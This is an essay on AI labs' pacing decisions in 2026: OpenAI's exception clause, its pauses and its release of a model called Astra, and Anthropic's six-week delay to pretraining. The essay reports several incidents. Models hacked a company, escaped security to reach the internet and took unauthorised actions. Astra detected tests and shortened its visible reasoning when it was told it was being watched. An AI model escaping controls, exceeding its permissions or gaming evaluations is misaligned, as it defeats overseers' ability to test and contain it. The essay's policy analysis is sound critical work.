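OpenAI wrote its exception in advance, adding to its safety framework in 2025 that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. 80,000 Hours paraphrases this as permission to cut corners if somebody else does. But OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit that it was making an adjustment, and check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

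If OpenAI used the clause and met those conditions, it wouldn't be breaking a promise, since everybody could read the exception beforehand. The clause might help, because the threat to stop pausing can discourage cheating in a repeated pause-or-race game. But it also makes the original requirements less valuable, since a careless rival is one of the most likely reasons for wanting to drop them. If every company had such a clause, a single reckless release could loosen the rules for all of them. OpenAI hasn't published how large an increase in risk it would consider meaningful, so outsiders can't predict when the exception would apply.

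### OpenAI's pauses and releases

OpenAI changed its plans several times in 2026 after bad news. In July it disclosed that its AI had hacked into the startup Hugging Face. In August it gave details of a two-week pause in training and of new security controls (Kahn, 2026). 80,000 Hours says OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was extremely good at hacking. In September OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had got round its security and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Later that month it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over concerns raised by its own researchers. KTVU reports that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

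The goal in each case was fairly narrow, which makes the pauses easier to defend. An engineer can tell whether a company has closed the hole through which a model reached the internet, but not whether it has prevented a catastrophe. Each company could also pause immediately, and stopping the affected work prevents the same accident from recurring while engineers look for the cause. OpenAI could have continued with tighter monitoring or trained its models without internet access, but it hasn't published a comparison of these options. Lotz reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

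These revisions were justified. OpenAI had planned to keep training but stopped when it learned that its controls didn't work. A critic might reply that OpenAI should have said in advance which failures would stop which work, instead of needing an accident to discover its policy. That criticism has some force because OpenAI didn't set a clear condition for starting again. According to the Associated Press, it said in September that it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition that only OpenAI can judge.

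The release of Astra is harder to defend. According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers found that the model detected about half the time that it was being tested. When they told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway, calling it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model".

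OpenAI could answer that an inconclusive test is not a failed one. It also gave access first to a limited set of organisations, as in option B, and said the public version would refuse advanced requests about hacking. If those restrictions hold, they reduce the harm users could do with Astra, but they are less reassuring about what the model might do on its own.

Bostrom's model shows roughly how much the testers' problem matters. Suppose a system recognises half of the tests it would otherwise fail and behaves well in them. Passing the first test then lowers the average risk from 40 percent to about 34 percent, rather than to 24 percent. The pass is still some evidence of safety, but a developer that would launch at 24 percent and not at 34 should wait for a better test. These percentages come from Bostrom's assumptions about superintelligence and are not estimates of Astra's risk.

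OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra when it had evidence of bad behaviour, but released its predecessor when it lacked good evidence. If it generally treats an inconclusive result as a pass, a model better at recognising tests will be more likely to reach the public. The company could avoid this by setting a minimum quality for the tests as well as for the model.

Releasing Astra looks more like a failure to let the tests affect the decision than an abandoned commitment, since no one has shown that it broke a specific promise. To judge the decision properly, one would need to know how likely OpenAI thought Astra was to cause severe harm, what benefits it expected, and what test result would have stopped the release. OpenAI hasn't published any of these. It also hasn't published how much its pauses reduced the risk or how much of its lead it lost by pausing.

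### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was delaying its next model. The delay did not follow an accident. Amodei had written in September that companies should slow down so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In a passage from his second essay, quoted by StanislavKrym, he says the company decided to require better alignment and security than it had at the time. It therefore moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.

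Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from building more capable models to safety and security work, after moving dozens earlier. It limited its own staff's use of one frontier model until it had done more testing. But its smaller research projects continue, and Amodei admits that they will make up for some of the delay, though far from all of it.

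The main alternative was to stop for longer. Amodei rejects that for the reasons he gave in September, AI's benefits and the danger of leaving it to authoritarian states, and because he believes developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone relevant joined. This is a fair request, because a joint pause would remove only the worry about authoritarian states. If Amodei's other two reasons are enough on their own, he would oppose even a perfectly enforced pause, and evidence that a treaty could work shouldn't change his mind.

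Anthropic hasn't estimated how much safer the six weeks will make its next model, but a break-even calculation shows how much the delay would have to reduce risk to be worthwhile. Suppose, very unfavourably to the delay, that it postpones by six weeks a superintelligence that would prevent every death. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 7.1 million more people would die. The delay would still save lives in expectation if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.09 percentage points. Lifland estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. If it postponed the benefits by the same amount, a reduction of about 0.005 points would be enough.

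Both figures are small, but a delay that helps a more reckless rival could raise the risk by more than that. Lifland's estimate suggests this danger is also small, because losing only a few days of progress gives a company's rivals little advantage. For the same reason, the delay won't gain the world much time, so most of its value has to come from what the security and alignment teams accomplish during the six weeks.

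Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* gives another reason to think so, METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the delay stopped all progress, six weeks would now mean as much lost progress as twelve would have then. Anthropic had gone public on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. This suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to hurt the company badly, but it is weak evidence, since other news may have moved the price and some investors may value safety.

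That makes it harder to know how sincere the delay is. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already questioned whether the industry should regulate itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei first called for a slower pace. After the November essay, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished a round of pretraining and would spend the next weeks refining those models anyway. Rojas reports that Anthropic had released two new models on 9 November, which is consistent with that suspicion but doesn't prove it.

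Others replied that a fake pause would be a foolish risk, since an employee could expose it and the company would lose people's trust for a small gain. Dearnaley pointed to the researchers Anthropic had moved to safety work. This seems the best evidence that the delay is real, because a company with an ordinary gap in its training schedule doesn't need to take more than 100 specialists off its most competitive work.

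The delay looks like a justified revision to the training schedule, if the higher standard is real. It also bears on the dispute about the February policy. Anthropic had said that it couldn't commit to industry-wide standards alone, but nine months later it unilaterally delayed its own training because its safeguards weren't good enough. Karnofsky's supporters can argue that this is how a flexible policy ought to work, since the company slowed down without a pledge forcing it to. His critics can argue that slowing down alone was evidently more feasible than the company had claimed. But the delay is limited evidence for the critics, because it was much shorter than the pause of years that the old policy might have required.

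Amodei says that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and that it would stop altogether if it no longer believed it could build AI safely. Mowshowitz replies that Amodei doesn't explain why the company would notice if that belief were false. Anthropic also hasn't published what would satisfy it in January, so if pretraining starts on time, outsiders won't know whether the safeguards met the new standard or the company relaxed it.

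Anthropic has used clearer conditions before. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that, after earlier incidents, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and paused some training environments while it improved its monitoring. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria. Even so, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than just ad hoc decisions to slow down.

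Anthropic could set similar criteria for January and ask outsiders to check whether it met them. It has begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who are supposed to have roughly the access of an employee. Mowshowitz says that AI companies aren't yet giving these evaluators everything they were promised. But the evaluators wouldn't need to see every trade secret to confirm that Anthropic had met conditions it published before it knew the results.
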